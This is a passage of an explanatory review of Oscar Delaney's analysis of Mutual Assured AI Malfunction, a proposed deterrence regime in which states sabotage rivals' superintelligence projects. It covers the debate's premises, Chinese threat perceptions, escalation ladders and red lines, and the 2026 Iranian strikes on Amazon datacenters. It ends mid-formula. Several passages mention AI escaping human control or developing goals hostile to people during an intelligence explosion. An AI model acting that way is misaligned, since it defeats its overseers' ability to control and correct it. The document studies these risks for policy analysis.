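# Oscar Delaney's "Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence"

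## The MAIM proposal and Delaney's restatement of it

*Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* (2025) is a literature review by Oscar Delaney, an associate researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS). It covers Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), the idea that great powers will sabotage any rival that tries to build artificial superintelligence (ASI) alone. ASI is AI that exceeds human ability in every strategically important domain. Delaney published the review on 9 December 2025 in his Substack newsletter, AGI Strategy, and IAPS later republished it. The views in it are his alone. The people he thanks for comments include Adam Khoja, who has defended MAIM in print, and David Abecassis, who has criticised it.

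The debate began in March 2025 with a paper by Dan Hendrycks (who directs the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (a former chief executive of Google), and Alexandr Wang (then head of the data company Scale AI). They proposed a strategy with three parts: deterrence between great powers (MAIM), controls to keep AI chips and dangerous models from terrorists, and investment in national competitiveness.

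### Why a state would attack a rival's AI project

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that a rival's ASI project threatens a state whether or not the rival can control the system. Losing control would endanger everybody, while keeping it would give the rival power that nobody else could match, because ASI would speed up all later military invention. Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two degrees of advantage. A cyberweapon that could wreck a country's infrastructure would give its owner wide power but leave the victim's nuclear missiles in place. A system that could find every submarine and mobile launcher, or shoot down whatever they fired, would cancel the victim's nuclear deterrent. They call this second outcome a strategic monopoly. Delaney and most of the later literature call it a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), meaning a lead so large that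 no rival, even a nuclear-armed one, could effectively resist.

They think the most likely route to such a lead is an intelligence recursion, meaning fully automated AI research in which AI systems build their successors. They ask the reader to imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. That would match the raw effort of a million researchers, but even a tenfold speedup overall would compress a decade of progress into a year, so a lead of a few months could grow to many years. They also think that a state that runs a recursion as fast as it can will probably lose control of it.

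Governments have considered drastic action over smaller shifts in power. Delaney notes that the United States weighed an attack on China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and that Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union.

Hendrycks and colleagues also argue that AI projects are easy targets. They call any attack meant to disrupt one a maiming attack, and they arrange the options on an escalation ladder from mild to severe. The ladder starts with espionage, followed by covert sabotage, such as an insider tampering with training data or hackers making chips fail slightly more often than they should. Next come open cyberattacks on a datacenter's cooling or power supply, then missiles, and finally attacks on many datacenters at once or threats against targets unrelated to AI. The defender has few good options. Burying a large datacenter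 would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and push the total cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site during construction. They conclude that MAIM is already the default, meaning that any state that bids for a monopoly must expect rivals to break its project before it finishes.

This default can still fail, so the paper also advises states on how to keep it stable. They should make the escalation ladder common knowledge, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack for the start of a war. They should improve their cyberattacks so that they don't need missiles, build datacenters far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. More unusually, they should agree to stay vulnerable to one another, as the superpowers did in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. They gave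 up most missile defences because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike. The standoff is meant to be temporary. The paper predicts that it will push states toward verification, and through verification toward a safer way of building advanced AI.

*Refining MAIM* (2025), by Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), provides terms for testing this. A red line is the act that triggers a response. Deterrence by denial discourages that act by making it likely to fail, while deterrence by punishment threatens harm that would leave the offender worse off even if the act succeeded. The two deterrence terms go back to Snyder in 1961, as *Beyond deterrence* recounts. Most of the ladder is denial, since the threatened loss is the project itself. The top, where states threaten assets unrelated to AI, is punishment. Abecassis thinks MAIM would move toward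 the top because sabotage would probably only delay a project, and delay would not deter a state that hopes to dominate the world.

### The comparison with nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM deliberately echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither side attacks because the other could still destroy it in return. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* (April 2025), Peter Wildeford and Delaney identified seven conditions that make MAD work, and did not think MAIM clearly met any of them.

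| What steadies nuclear deterrence | Wildeford and Delaney's judgement of MAIM |
|---|---|
| A clear red line: the launch of a weapon | Fails. Progress toward ASI is gradual, with no single moment to react to |
| Both sides can see an attack coming | Fails. Projects may be hidden or dispersed, and outsiders may misjudge how capable a system is |
| The victim knows who attacked | Fails. An advanced AI could imitate another state's methods |
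| The means of retaliation survive a first strike | Uncertain. Nobody knows what an attack with advanced AI could disable |
| Retaliation almost certainly succeeds | Uncertain. A state can rebuild datacenters or move its training runs |
| The weapons stay under their owners' control | Uncertain. An advanced AI might escape |
| Both sides understand all of the above | Fails. States do not yet think in these terms |

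In September, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the list holds MAIM to the wrong standard. MAD threatens retaliation for an attack, whereas MAIM threatens to disable a project before it can lead to one, which they liken to American efforts against Iran's nuclear programme. They argue that a state acting in advance does not depend on retaliation, and that its threat works whether or not anyone can trace the sabotage. They say the parallel with MAD was only a teaching aid.

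On retaliation they are right. A remark in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic paper, shows how much work retaliation does in the nuclear case. Suppose a first strike succeeds with probability π and wins a prize V, that failure brings nuclear ruin at cost D, and that the attacker pays a further cost I either way. Striking pays only if the prize exceeds

V* = (I + (1 − π)D) / π.

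Suppose D is 100 and I is 1. If the strike works half the time, the prize must be worth more than 102. If it works one time in ten, the prize must be worth more than 910, and as π approaches zero no prize is large enough. The loser of an AI race has no such protection, because once the winner has a powerful AI that obeys it, nobody can hit back. That is a good argument against waiting to retaliate, but it does not apply to sabotage beforehand, which is all that Hendrycks and Khoja need. Retaliation still matters, but now as a threat to the saboteur, who must expect an American response to an attack on American datacenters.

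Hendrycks and Khoja's answer on attribution also mostly succeeds, because a ruined training run sets its owner back equally whoever ruined it. The objection was also slightly misdirected. Wildeford and Delaney had in mind attacks by AI systems that nobody could trace to an operator, and a commenter on their article pointed out that MAIM is not about attacks that AIs perform. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want early, mild sabotage to warn a rival that worse will follow, and it can't do that if the rival blames faulty hardware. The original paper had considered it an advantage that sabotage could pass for a hardware fault.

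Loss of control probably should not have been on the list. It matters for nuclear weapons because a state must store its deterrent for decades without an accident. Under MAIM, the deterrent is malware and missiles, not ASI. The risk that a rival's system will escape is a reason to sabotage that system, and Hendrycks and Khoja treat it as one.

The reply is much weaker on visibility. If anything, acting in advance makes visibility more important, because a state that plans to retaliate can wait until missiles are in the air, while a saboteur has to judge an unfinished project from outside. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* had made this point in August 2025. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would provoke early or mistaken attacks in any race to ASI, with or without MAIM. That may well be true, but a saboteur would still lack the information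 needed to judge a rival's project.

The word "preemption" makes the task sound easier than it is. Strategists usually call an attack preemptive when it forestalls an imminent attack, and preventive when it stops a rival from becoming dangerous later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang wrote of "preventive sabotage". Critics also used the term "preventive". *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites the April critique alongside a RAND working paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash on the risks of "preventive attack". The earlier term, "preventive", fits better because Hendrycks and Khoja expect a recursion to take months to years to produce ASI, so a state that attacks early in that period is acting on a forecast.

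A saboteur still needs a red line, or at least some idea of when to act. Hendrycks and Khoja defend theirs with separate arguments about recursion as a trigger and the uses of ambiguity, which have to be judged independently of the distinction between retaliation and preemption.

The distinction also doesn't make a strike more likely to work. Success matters at least as much under denial, because the project's failure is the only threatened consequence. On this point, Hendrycks and Khoja argue that datacenters are huge, hot and expensive, that security at most AI companies is lax, and that the supply chain for the best chips is fragile. These facts support their case only as long as they remain true. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) says that if projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain, a situation it calls dangerously unstable.

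The remaining issue is mutual understanding. In their reply, Hendrycks and Khoja predict that security officials will grasp the stakes and that norms will follow. They compare this to MAD, which would have sounded absurd in 1930 but later became orthodoxy. They may be right, but until that happens, China could sabotage an American project without having deterred anyone, because a threat can't change the other side's plans if they don't know about it.

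### Delaney's version of the argument

By December Delaney had largely dropped the nuclear comparison. He notes that much of the criticism had turned on differences from MAD, and he accepts the reply that the analogy was loose and the argument stands without it. What he tests instead is a chain of three premises:

1. China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States develops ASI and no other country has similarly advanced capabilities.
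2. If premise 1 holds, China will carry out maiming attacks to avoid that fate.
3. If premises 1 and 2 hold, the United States "will back down rather than risk WW3".

The first conclusion, descriptive MAIM, is the prediction that the United States will not develop ASI unilaterally, because of maiming threats, maiming attacks or both. The second, normative MAIM, is the claim that the safest likely path to ASI is for the two countries to raise their capabilities together, slowly and safely, under a continuing threat of maiming, and that altruistic actors should therefore try to bring this about.

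Delaney's definitions are stricter than the wording suggests. Near-total disempowerment means that the Chinese Communist Party has lost power entirely or that China is no longer a great power. The second premise holds only if the attacks delay American AI development by at least six months, so nuisance hacking would not count.

The chain also differs from the one he and Wildeford drew up in April, which began with the claim that ASI leads to world domination. The new one begins with China's expectation that it will. This premise is easier to satisfy in one respect, because a Chinese government that wrongly feared domination would have the same motive to attack. The April version ended with a stable peace between the two powers. In December, Delaney removes stability from the premises and treats it as a further question, which depends on whether each side can verify what the other is doing.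 His descriptive conclusion covers attacks as well as threats, so it could come true even if deterrence failed and China had to use force.

Delaney keeps prediction and recommendation apart because earlier writers had conflated them. In April he and Wildeford had complained that they could not tell whether Hendrycks and colleagues were predicting the regime or recommending it. He now reads the original paper as defending both claims. The prediction depends on how Beijing and Washington would behave, while the recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how much a delay would help make ASI safe, and how good a future shared with China would be. A reader could therefore accept either claim without the other.

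To keep the chain manageable, Delaney makes the explicit simplifying assumption that the United States leads and China attacks, although the same logic would apply with the roles reversed. He suggests that Russia could take China's place and may have more reason to attack, since it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a country in Russia's position might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The chance that any country attacks is therefore at least as high as the chance that China does.

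He also treats each country as a single agent that makes coherent decisions. He finds this somewhat accurate for China and less so for the United States, where private companies make many of the key choices, but he expects the US government to take more control once attacks begin. That defence is weakest before any attack, when the companies still make many of those choices. A commenter on his Substack objected to the assumption for China as well, arguing that its leaders are ageing party officials whose technology advisers will always find it easy to assure them that China is only slightly behind.

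Delaney's April critique argued against MAIM, whereas his December review collects the strongest reasons on each side, including some he doesn't endorse. The shift between them is partly due to this difference in genre. The review also uses several of Hendrycks and Khoja's points, including the deterrent value of ambiguity and the speed with which strategic norms can change, to counter objections that Delaney once made himself. He now considers each premise of descriptive MAIM more likely than not, but multiplying their probabilities gives only about 25%, so he still thinks mutual sabotage probably won't work.

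## What China could observe, and what it would fear

Delaney gives about a 70% chance to his first premise, that China will expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops ASI. That estimate depends on whether an American decisive strategic advantage is possible, whether Chinese intelligence would see one coming, and whether the leaders in Beijing would believe their analysts. China's fears may not match the real risk, since it could expect an advantage that was never possible or miss one that was a year away.

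The date the United States reaches ASI matters little in itself. Delaney notes that no threshold gives supremacy to a country that reaches it a week early. If Chinese systems always stay nearly as good as American ones, China can come second and remain a great power. So Chinese leaders could accept the premise and still not be alarmed, because they expect to keep up.

### Could a lead become decisive?

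The argument that one side could gain a decisive strategic advantage (DSA) starts with the intelligence recursion, which could stretch a lead of a few months into one of many years. Delaney thinks the recursion could go very far, since chip production and algorithms both have room to improve by many orders of magnitude. The leader could also use its AI to hinder rival projects while it built up an economic, industrial and finally military advantage.

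Nuclear weapons are the biggest obstacle. A country can disconnect its nuclear command systems from outside networks so a cyberattack can't reach them. Delaney also considers tiny drones that would block missile launchers with small explosions, but doubts they would block every launcher. Partial success would not be enough, because an attack that disabled 95% of an arsenal of 600 warheads would leave 30. To leave fewer than one on average, it would have to disable more than 99.8%.

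*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States might reassure its rivals, describes the same hurdle in terms of expected harm. A state has a DSA over a nuclear power only if it can reduce the expected harm from retaliation below a level it would find disastrous. The paper cites forthcoming work by Coates, who concludes that even sole possession of powerful AI would probably not achieve this. By contrast, Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *On MAIM and Superintelligence Strategy* that sufficiently strong AI could presumably upend nuclear deterrence, perhaps through drone swarms, new electromagnetic weapons or things nobody has imagined yet. It is hard to rule out unimagined weapons or to estimate how likely they are.

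The nuclear objection applies to only part of what Delaney means by disempowerment. His definition also includes China ceasing to be a great power, which could happen even if it kept its entire nuclear arsenal. Mowshowitz argues that if AI does most of the world's work, economic power will depend largely on how much AI a country can run. China would hardly start a nuclear war because its share of world output was shrinking. This makes the premise easier to defend than the claim that ASI would defeat a nuclear arsenal.

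It also makes computing power central. In discussing China's hope of following closely, Delaney says that a country short of chips may not be competitive even with equally good models. If China had, for illustration, a tenth of the American computing power, it could run only 1,000 copies of an AI researcher while the United States ran 10,000 copies of the same model.

Chinese readers may get a more optimistic picture. Zhou Li (2026), in *从技术变革到全球治理，人工智能的发展态势与秩序构建*, a September commentary on AI and world order, says that the gap at the frontier keeps narrowing. He points to Kimi K3, a Chinese model that the evaluation firm Artificial Analysis ranked fourth out of 189, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. He also reports a common industry view that electricity has replaced chips as the hard limit on growth, which would favour China. But such rankings cover only released models, and a lab could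 run an intelligence recursion on models it has not released.

### Watching and stealing

Delaney expects China to follow American AI closely, because it has a strong interest in doing so, its intelligence services are capable, and American labs are probably not secure enough to keep them out. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a report on how to secure American AI research, goes further and claims that China has "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs. This is a judgement, not a count of known breaches, but it fits Hendrycks and Khoja's description of lax security.

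Delaney concedes that predicting the effects of an unprecedented technology is much harder than spying on its development. He also notes that influential people in China seem more sceptical than Americans that large language models will scale up to superintelligence. If the sceptics are wrong, an American ASI could take China by surprise while it is working on other designs, perhaps ones that need fewer chips.

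If the takeoff from automated research to ASI is very fast, China may not notice in time, but if it is very slow, China can keep up and the United States never gains a DSA. Delaney thinks a takeoff lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. A sudden breakthrough could leave China too little time, though he would find one surprising after years of fairly steady progress.

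China could still have little warning. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025, AI goes from automating programming to superintelligence within a year. On that schedule, Chinese analysts would have only months to recognise what was happening and persuade the leadership. A slower takeoff would give them more time.

Weak security could also give China less reason to fear an American lead, because a spy who can report on an American model may be able to copy it. If the labs leaked everything, the United States would have no large lead in models. The argument therefore works best if China can learn enough about American progress to know when to act, but can't steal the models.

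That combination is plausible, because news of a lab's progress is much easier to steal than a model. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up a trained model. Even at half a byte each, they would fill 1.4 terabytes, and a lab can watch for transfers of that size. But an employee can reveal in one sentence that AI now runs most of the experiments.

A stolen model also loses its value quickly during recursive self-improvement, so China would have to keep stealing models late into the takeoff, and would still need the chips to run them. Theft therefore does most to weaken the motive to attack when takeoff is slow and a single copy stays useful for a long time. This is a problem for the premise, because a slow takeoff is also when China could see most clearly what was happening. In a fast takeoff, theft helps China less and the reason to attack is stronger, but its leaders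 have less time to become convinced.

### What Chinese leaders seem to believe

The commenter on Delaney's review who described China's leaders as ageing officials with reassuring advisers thinks 70% is much too high. He thinks disempowerment by ASI will sound outlandish to them unless the United States visibly uses AI to dominate other countries, and he does not expect them to see China as a future Venezuela. He thinks they would monitor the possibility but would not start a war over it.

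Another commenter is about 90% confident that China will worry enough about American AI to sabotage it. He expects AI that can hack on its own, or help make biological weapons, to get the government's attention well before anything like ASI exists. He adds that China doesn't need to believe in a DSA, because its habit of seeking strategic parity is reason enough to weaken or steal from American projects. (He also offers a counterexample to his own view. By his account, the Soviet Union held back its own bioweapons programme for decades because Stalin had endorsed a false theory of genetics.)

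The prediction about hacking has held up well. In September 2026 Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI in a magazine of the Cyberspace Administration. He called AI a new strategic battleground among major powers, according to China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026). The list of dangers in Jinrongjie's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a Chinese financial site's report on the essay, has six items:

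- threats to political security, such as deepfakes and automated propaganda
- more powerful cyberattacks
- espionage and leaks of data
- foreign monopolies and technology controls
- strain on social governance
- a transformation of warfare

In discussing cyberattacks, Chen names two American models, Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5-Cyber, as signs of a new stage in which AI finds security flaws on an industrial scale and endangers China's critical infrastructure. China Daily's English report omits both names.

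None of the six items is superintelligence. The first comes closest to Delaney's premise, since he counts the fall of the Communist Party as disempowerment and Chen fears for the Party's political system. But Chen is worried about hostile groups using today's AI to spread rumours, not about an American ASI that could remove the Party at will. In The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke writes that Beijing's more immediate fear is that people will use AI to tear society apart before any rogue AI does.

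In the same month, Beijing dismissed American calls to slow AI development, as Rao (2026) reported in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*. A government that expected American ASI to ruin it should have welcomed those calls. The dismissal is only modest evidence against the premise, though, because Beijing may have suspected that the proposal would mostly slow China.

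*Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published a stronger warning in November. Qing Yuan (2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the real challenges of global AI governance"), writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. The article adds that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival. The journal's website ran the passage again eleven days later in *人工智能全球治理面临哪些现实挑战* (2026), so its publication was probably not one editor's mistake.

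It is less clear how much this reveals about the leadership. *Trump on superintelligence*, a post by jacquesthibs (2026) on the forum LessWrong, reports that the China analyst Matt Sheehan called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. The post adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the Chinese term can have the looser meaning "intelligence burst".

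More importantly, Qing Yuan fears a loss of control over AI, wherever it happens. He complains about the United States without naming it, saying that "certain countries" impose export controls, split the supply chain and form exclusive clubs. But he does not warn that one of them could build a superintelligence and use it against China. He proposes cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as disaster relief and public health, and keeping AI under human control. According to Xinhua's *强化风险意识 确保安全可控* (2026), Xi Jinping had called for human control in a July speech, in which he also objected to countries that put their own security above everybody else's.

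Delaney counts a takeover by a misaligned ASI as disempowerment, so both fears support his premise as he defines it. But they give China different reasons to act. Fear of American dominance is a reason to stop the United States or catch up with it. Catching up does nothing to relieve the fear of losing control, because that fear applies equally to a Chinese ASI.

Chinese companies seem to take human-level AI more seriously than ASI. They strike jacquesthibs as "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning that they are convinced artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly human-level AI, is coming but have not accepted what might follow. They are still interested in recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement a very plain idea. But according to ChinaTalk's *How China Hopes to Build AGI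 Through Self-Improvement*, many Chinese scientists picture human-level intelligence that has to learn from the physical world, rather than a rapid loop in software. Officials who share that picture might look for progress in robots and overlook recursive self-improvement inside an American datacenter.

There are exceptions. The Jamestown Foundation (2025) quotes Wu Yongming, Alibaba's chief executive, who called AGI a certainty and ASI the ultimate goal, and argues that the party-state now considers general intelligence both attainable and necessary. But the party-state could believe this without expecting a foreign ASI to end China's independence.

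Overall, the evidence from 2026 makes 70% look somewhat high. Public statements are an imperfect guide, since officials who privately feared an American ASI would not want to advertise their weakness. The government is also clearly paying more attention to AI as a security threat, as Delaney predicted. But he based his figure on awareness growing greatly "in the coming years", and there may not be enough time for that if AI advances as fast as *AI 2027* imagines.

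### Would American promises help?

Even an overwhelming American lead would not disempower China if the United States chose to leave it alone. Delaney discusses this under his second premise, on whether China will attack, but it matters just as much to the first, because China's expectations depend on American intentions as well as power.

Delaney doubts that China would trust American assurances. The United States has sometimes pursued regime change against governments that challenged its core interests, and once it had a decisive strategic advantage (DSA), nobody could pressure it to keep its word. It might also want to weaken China before China caught up. On the other hand, even with a DSA making victory nearly certain, a confrontation could reduce American trade, divert resources from rapid economic growth, or expose American cities to any surviving warheads.

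Patell and Guest examine how the United States could convince others of its restraint, which they define as a policy of not "trampling" rivals (attacking their survival) even when AI makes it easy. One way to show restraint is through costly signals, actions with a downside that either reveals a state's intentions or changes its incentives. For example, the United States could publicly promise to respect other countries' sovereignty, so that breaking its word would damage its reputation.

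Patell and Guest give two reasons why AI makes such signals less convincing. The first, which they call the power-shift problem, is that a penalty that seems large today may look trivial beside what a state could gain from a DSA. An aggressive government could make the promise and break it once it had the DSA. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to China, and other countries might have little power left to do so. The second, the type-shift problem, is that intentions change, both because new people take office and because power changes the people who hold it, so China might believe the current president and still fear the next one.

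A foreclosure guarantee tries to avoid both problems by making trampling difficult or impossible, so that what a future government wants matters less. Delaney mentions that the United States could take a step in this direction by writing into its AI models' specifications that they must not help overthrow foreign governments, and must block attempts to build a new AI without that rule. He suspects the United States would be reluctant to constrain itself so tightly. Patell and Guest think that if a DSA were certain, a credible commitment would be difficult and might require technical breakthroughs as well as a major policy effort.

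They are more hopeful about the realistic case, in which China is unsure whether a DSA is possible, whether the United States will get one, and whether it would use one to trample China. Suppose Chinese leaders would attack only if they saw more than a 10% chance of being trampled. If they were certain that the United States would gain a DSA, American promises would have to bring the chance of hostile use below 10%. If they saw a 50% chance that a DSA is possible, and a 50% chance that the United States would get it if so, the promises would only have to bring the chance of hostile use below 40%. The promises might also not need to last forever, if China expected to catch up eventually.

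The example also shows that China could attack even if the first premise is false. Leaders who see a 15% chance of being disempowered don't *expect* it, but they might still decide that sabotage is worth the risk.

American restraint also does nothing about the danger Qing Yuan describes. A president can promise not to use an ASI against China, and China might even believe the promise, but it offers no protection if the president can't control the ASI. To calm that fear, the United States would have to show that its system was safe, or not build it.

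## Red lines, credible threats and escalation

Even if China expected an American ASI to ruin it, it would still have to decide whether to attack, and the United States would have to decide how to respond. Delaney gives about 60% to each of his next two premises: that China will carry out maiming attacks, and that the United States will then back down rather than risk a third world war. The two decisions depend on each other. China is less likely to attack if it expects fierce retaliation. If the United States expects China to attack and expects to back down itself, Delaney notes, its best strategy may be not to race, or at least not visibly.

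Delaney's version of the escalation ladder starts with cyberattacks, followed by untraceable sabotage of datacenters, assassinations of leading researchers, and conventional missile strikes. The top two steps are nuclear strikes on AI sites and nuclear detonations high in the atmosphere that would wreck electronics across the continental United States. He thinks the likelihood of an attack falls steeply as its severity rises. A commenter on his review roughly estimates the likelihood at 95% for the milder attacks and 20% for direct strikes.

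Holding both premises is awkward, because China is most likely to make the attacks that the United States could most easily absorb and least likely to risk those that would force the United States to stop.

### Where would the red line be?

MAIM's main proposed red line is an intelligence recursion, but labs automate their research by degrees. Engineers might use AI first to write code, then to run experiments, and later to choose which experiments to run. Suppose that AI makes a lab's research 10% faster each month. The lab would work at about twice its original speed after seven months and about ten times after two years, but no single month would stand out. The United States could exploit this through what Delaney and others call salami-slicing, enlarging its datacenters and training runs in steps that are each too small to justify an attack.

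Abecassis's essay for MIRI lists seven conditions for successful deterrence, and the first three concern the red line. A state must be unable to take the unwanted action without crossing the line, and its rival must be able to monitor the line and communicate it clearly. The rival must also have the capability and the will to carry out its threat. Finally, the threatened harm must outweigh the possible gain, and the state under threat must take harm and gain into account when it acts.

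Abecassis thinks MAIM's biggest problem is its red line. Waiting for a recursion means reacting "as late in the game as one could possibly react", because a permitted use of AI, such as writing software without supervision, is only a short step from a forbidden one. An earlier line would be hard to draw, since a model that is better at programming in general is probably also better at AI research. Developers can't reliably predict what their next model will be able to do, they often add to its abilities after the main training run, and foreign spies would have to judge all this from outside.

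He also finds the original proposal circular. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hoped that states could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections, but China would need those inspections to know when to carry out the threat. To get around this, Abecassis suggests, China might have to threaten assets with no clear link to dangerous AI, and states have good reason to resist such threats as blackmail.

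Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be. Delaney gives the example of Russian jets and drones near NATO countries. Nobody has specified exactly what would get them shot down, but Russia would probably be bolder if it knew that NATO would never fire.

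This is a good answer to salami-slicing. If the United States thinks each small step has a 5% chance of provoking an attack, then ten steps together have a 40% chance, and it can't treat any of them as safe. But it is a poor answer to the monitoring problem. NATO can see a jet in its airspace, and the United States would notice if its power grid went down. In those cases only the defender's response is uncertain, whereas China would also be uncertain about what the United States had done. The commenter on Delaney's review adds that even the lab may not know how close it is to a recursion.

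In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a commentary for the research organisation RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) feared that this uncertainty would make both governments watch each other with near-paranoid intensity. This could lead to a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", a phrase Mazarr repeats in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*. A vague threat would do nothing to prevent that outcome.

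Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that early, mild attacks can show where the red line is. Delaney agrees that China would probably begin with cyberattacks and small-scale sabotage, which would leave time to negotiate. But as he says elsewhere in the review, states already treat cyberattacks as normal. This makes them a low-risk option for China but also a weak signal, since Washington may see another intrusion as routine. China could privately explain what an attack was for, but only by admitting responsibility.

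The circularity is less serious than it first appears because American labs protect their secrets so poorly that China could base its first threats on espionage. It could then use any inspections it won to make later threats more precise, though the first threats would still rest on the worst information. Abecassis would rather set the red line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large datacenters. Both are far easier to monitor than the automation of research, but a line there would also hold back a lot of useful AI.

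### Would China attack?

Delaney doubts that China would strike American datacenters, mainly because it would fear the American response. No two nuclear-armed rivals have fought a major direct war, and a strike on American soil could start one, especially if Washington had publicly promised to retaliate. The datacenters may also serve the wider economy and the armed forces, so the United States might not see an attack as limited even if China meant it to be.

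Delaney observes in a footnote that China's long-range missiles apparently can't deliver a strike that the United States would know to be non-nuclear. American commanders might have to decide how to respond before they knew whether the incoming missiles were nuclear. In practice, then, the escalation ladder has a large gap between covert methods and China's next step, which could look like the start of a nuclear war.

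Mazarr doubts that China has the capability either. He argues that neither China nor the US could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. This limit matters less if only a few sites can run the most advanced projects, and Delaney considers computing power very centralised at present. The number of sites China would have to hit depends on how widely American companies have distributed their computing power by the time of an attack.

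Norms are another obstacle, since strikes on a rival's civilian AI projects are far outside accepted behaviour. Rehman and colleagues called the threat of sabotage "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the threat is self-defence rather than aggression, because the bid for total dominance is the coercive act. Even if they are right about the ethics, the change in norms they predict would make an attack easier only if it came before the crisis, and China's leaders might have only months to rethink decades of policy.

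The sharpest disagreement is over how likely war is. Hendrycks and Khoja write that if states are rational and don't cooperate, "escalation is unavoidable". In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a RAND working paper, Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios for a preventive war over AGI and judge its probability low in absolute terms. They also think a state is more likely to start a war to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent someone else's. That would reverse the roles in Delaney's example, with the United States attacking China to stop it catching up.

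The two pairs are partly answering different questions. Burdette and Demelash estimate the risk of war, while the escalation that Hendrycks and Khoja expect starts with covert sabotage. The risk of war also depends on what leaders believe. Another version of the RAND study, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, puts it highest when leaders expect explosive growth and decisive military advantages from AGI, especially if they also expect rapid change and a lasting benefit from being first, according to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI. Delaney's second premise assumes much of this, because it applies only if China already expects disempowerment. The overall risk of war could therefore be low even if a China that feared disempowerment would be likely to try sabotage.

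### The attacks on Amazon's datacenters

The taboo on attacking datacenters has already weakened. On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates, and another strike damaged a third in Bahrain. The Uptime Institute, an industry body, called it the first confirmed military attack on a hyperscale (very large) cloud provider, according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*. Kahn (2026) reported that the outages affected banking and payments. In July, Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had destroyed Amazon's central site in Bahrain with cruise missiles. Nicol-Schwarz and Lim (2026) reported the claim in *Iran says it attacked Amazon data infrastructure in Bahrain* but could not verify it.

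This is a limited precedent for MAIM. Tuoi Tre News reported that Iran was retaliating for American and Israeli strikes that had killed its supreme leader. Iranian state media said Iran targeted the Bahrain site for supporting the American military, according to Torre News' *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military* (2026). Iran was not trying to stop anyone from building ASI. It was also already at war, it hit sites in the Gulf rather than in the United States, and it has no nuclear weapons, so the American response is weak evidence of how Washington would treat a nuclear-armed attacker.

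The case does show that a state at war will treat American commercial datacenters as military targets. This supports Delaney's remark that attacks on AI infrastructure in the United States would seem less outlandish if China and the United States were already fighting over Taiwan. The case gives much less reason to expect China to start a war by attacking datacenters.

### Would sabotage stop a project or only delay it?

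More than six months after the March strikes in the Gulf, a site in Abu Dhabi and another in Bahrain were still mostly offline, and Amazon had given no date for finishing repairs, according to MSN's *The Gulf's AI nightmare came courtesy of an Iranian drone* (2026). Tangermann (2026), in *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data*, reported that some customer data was permanently lost. But Amazon told its clients to move their data to other regions. An AI company with spare capacity elsewhere could likewise move its work, so destroying one site may not stop a project.

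Abecassis expects covert methods to achieve even less. Developers monitor training closely and can restore an earlier saved version of the model if they notice tampering. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In two tabletop exercises, *Superintelligence Rising* and *AI 2027*, the teams playing the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. Both sides slowed down, but Abecassis had not yet seen a game in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes halted AI development. He admits that the sample is small. The players also had to guess the effects of sabotage, so the games are better evidence of what people would try than of what would work.

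Rehman and colleagues raised a different problem. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project, and it would lose about as much if it carried on and its rivals sabotaged the project. So it might as well carry on and hope the sabotage fails.

A little algebra shows how strong this objection is. Let *q* be the probability that sabotage succeeds, *G* the gain from finishing the project rather than stopping, and *C* the extra harm a state suffers from sabotage compared with stopping voluntarily. Racing pays if

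(1 − q)G > qC.

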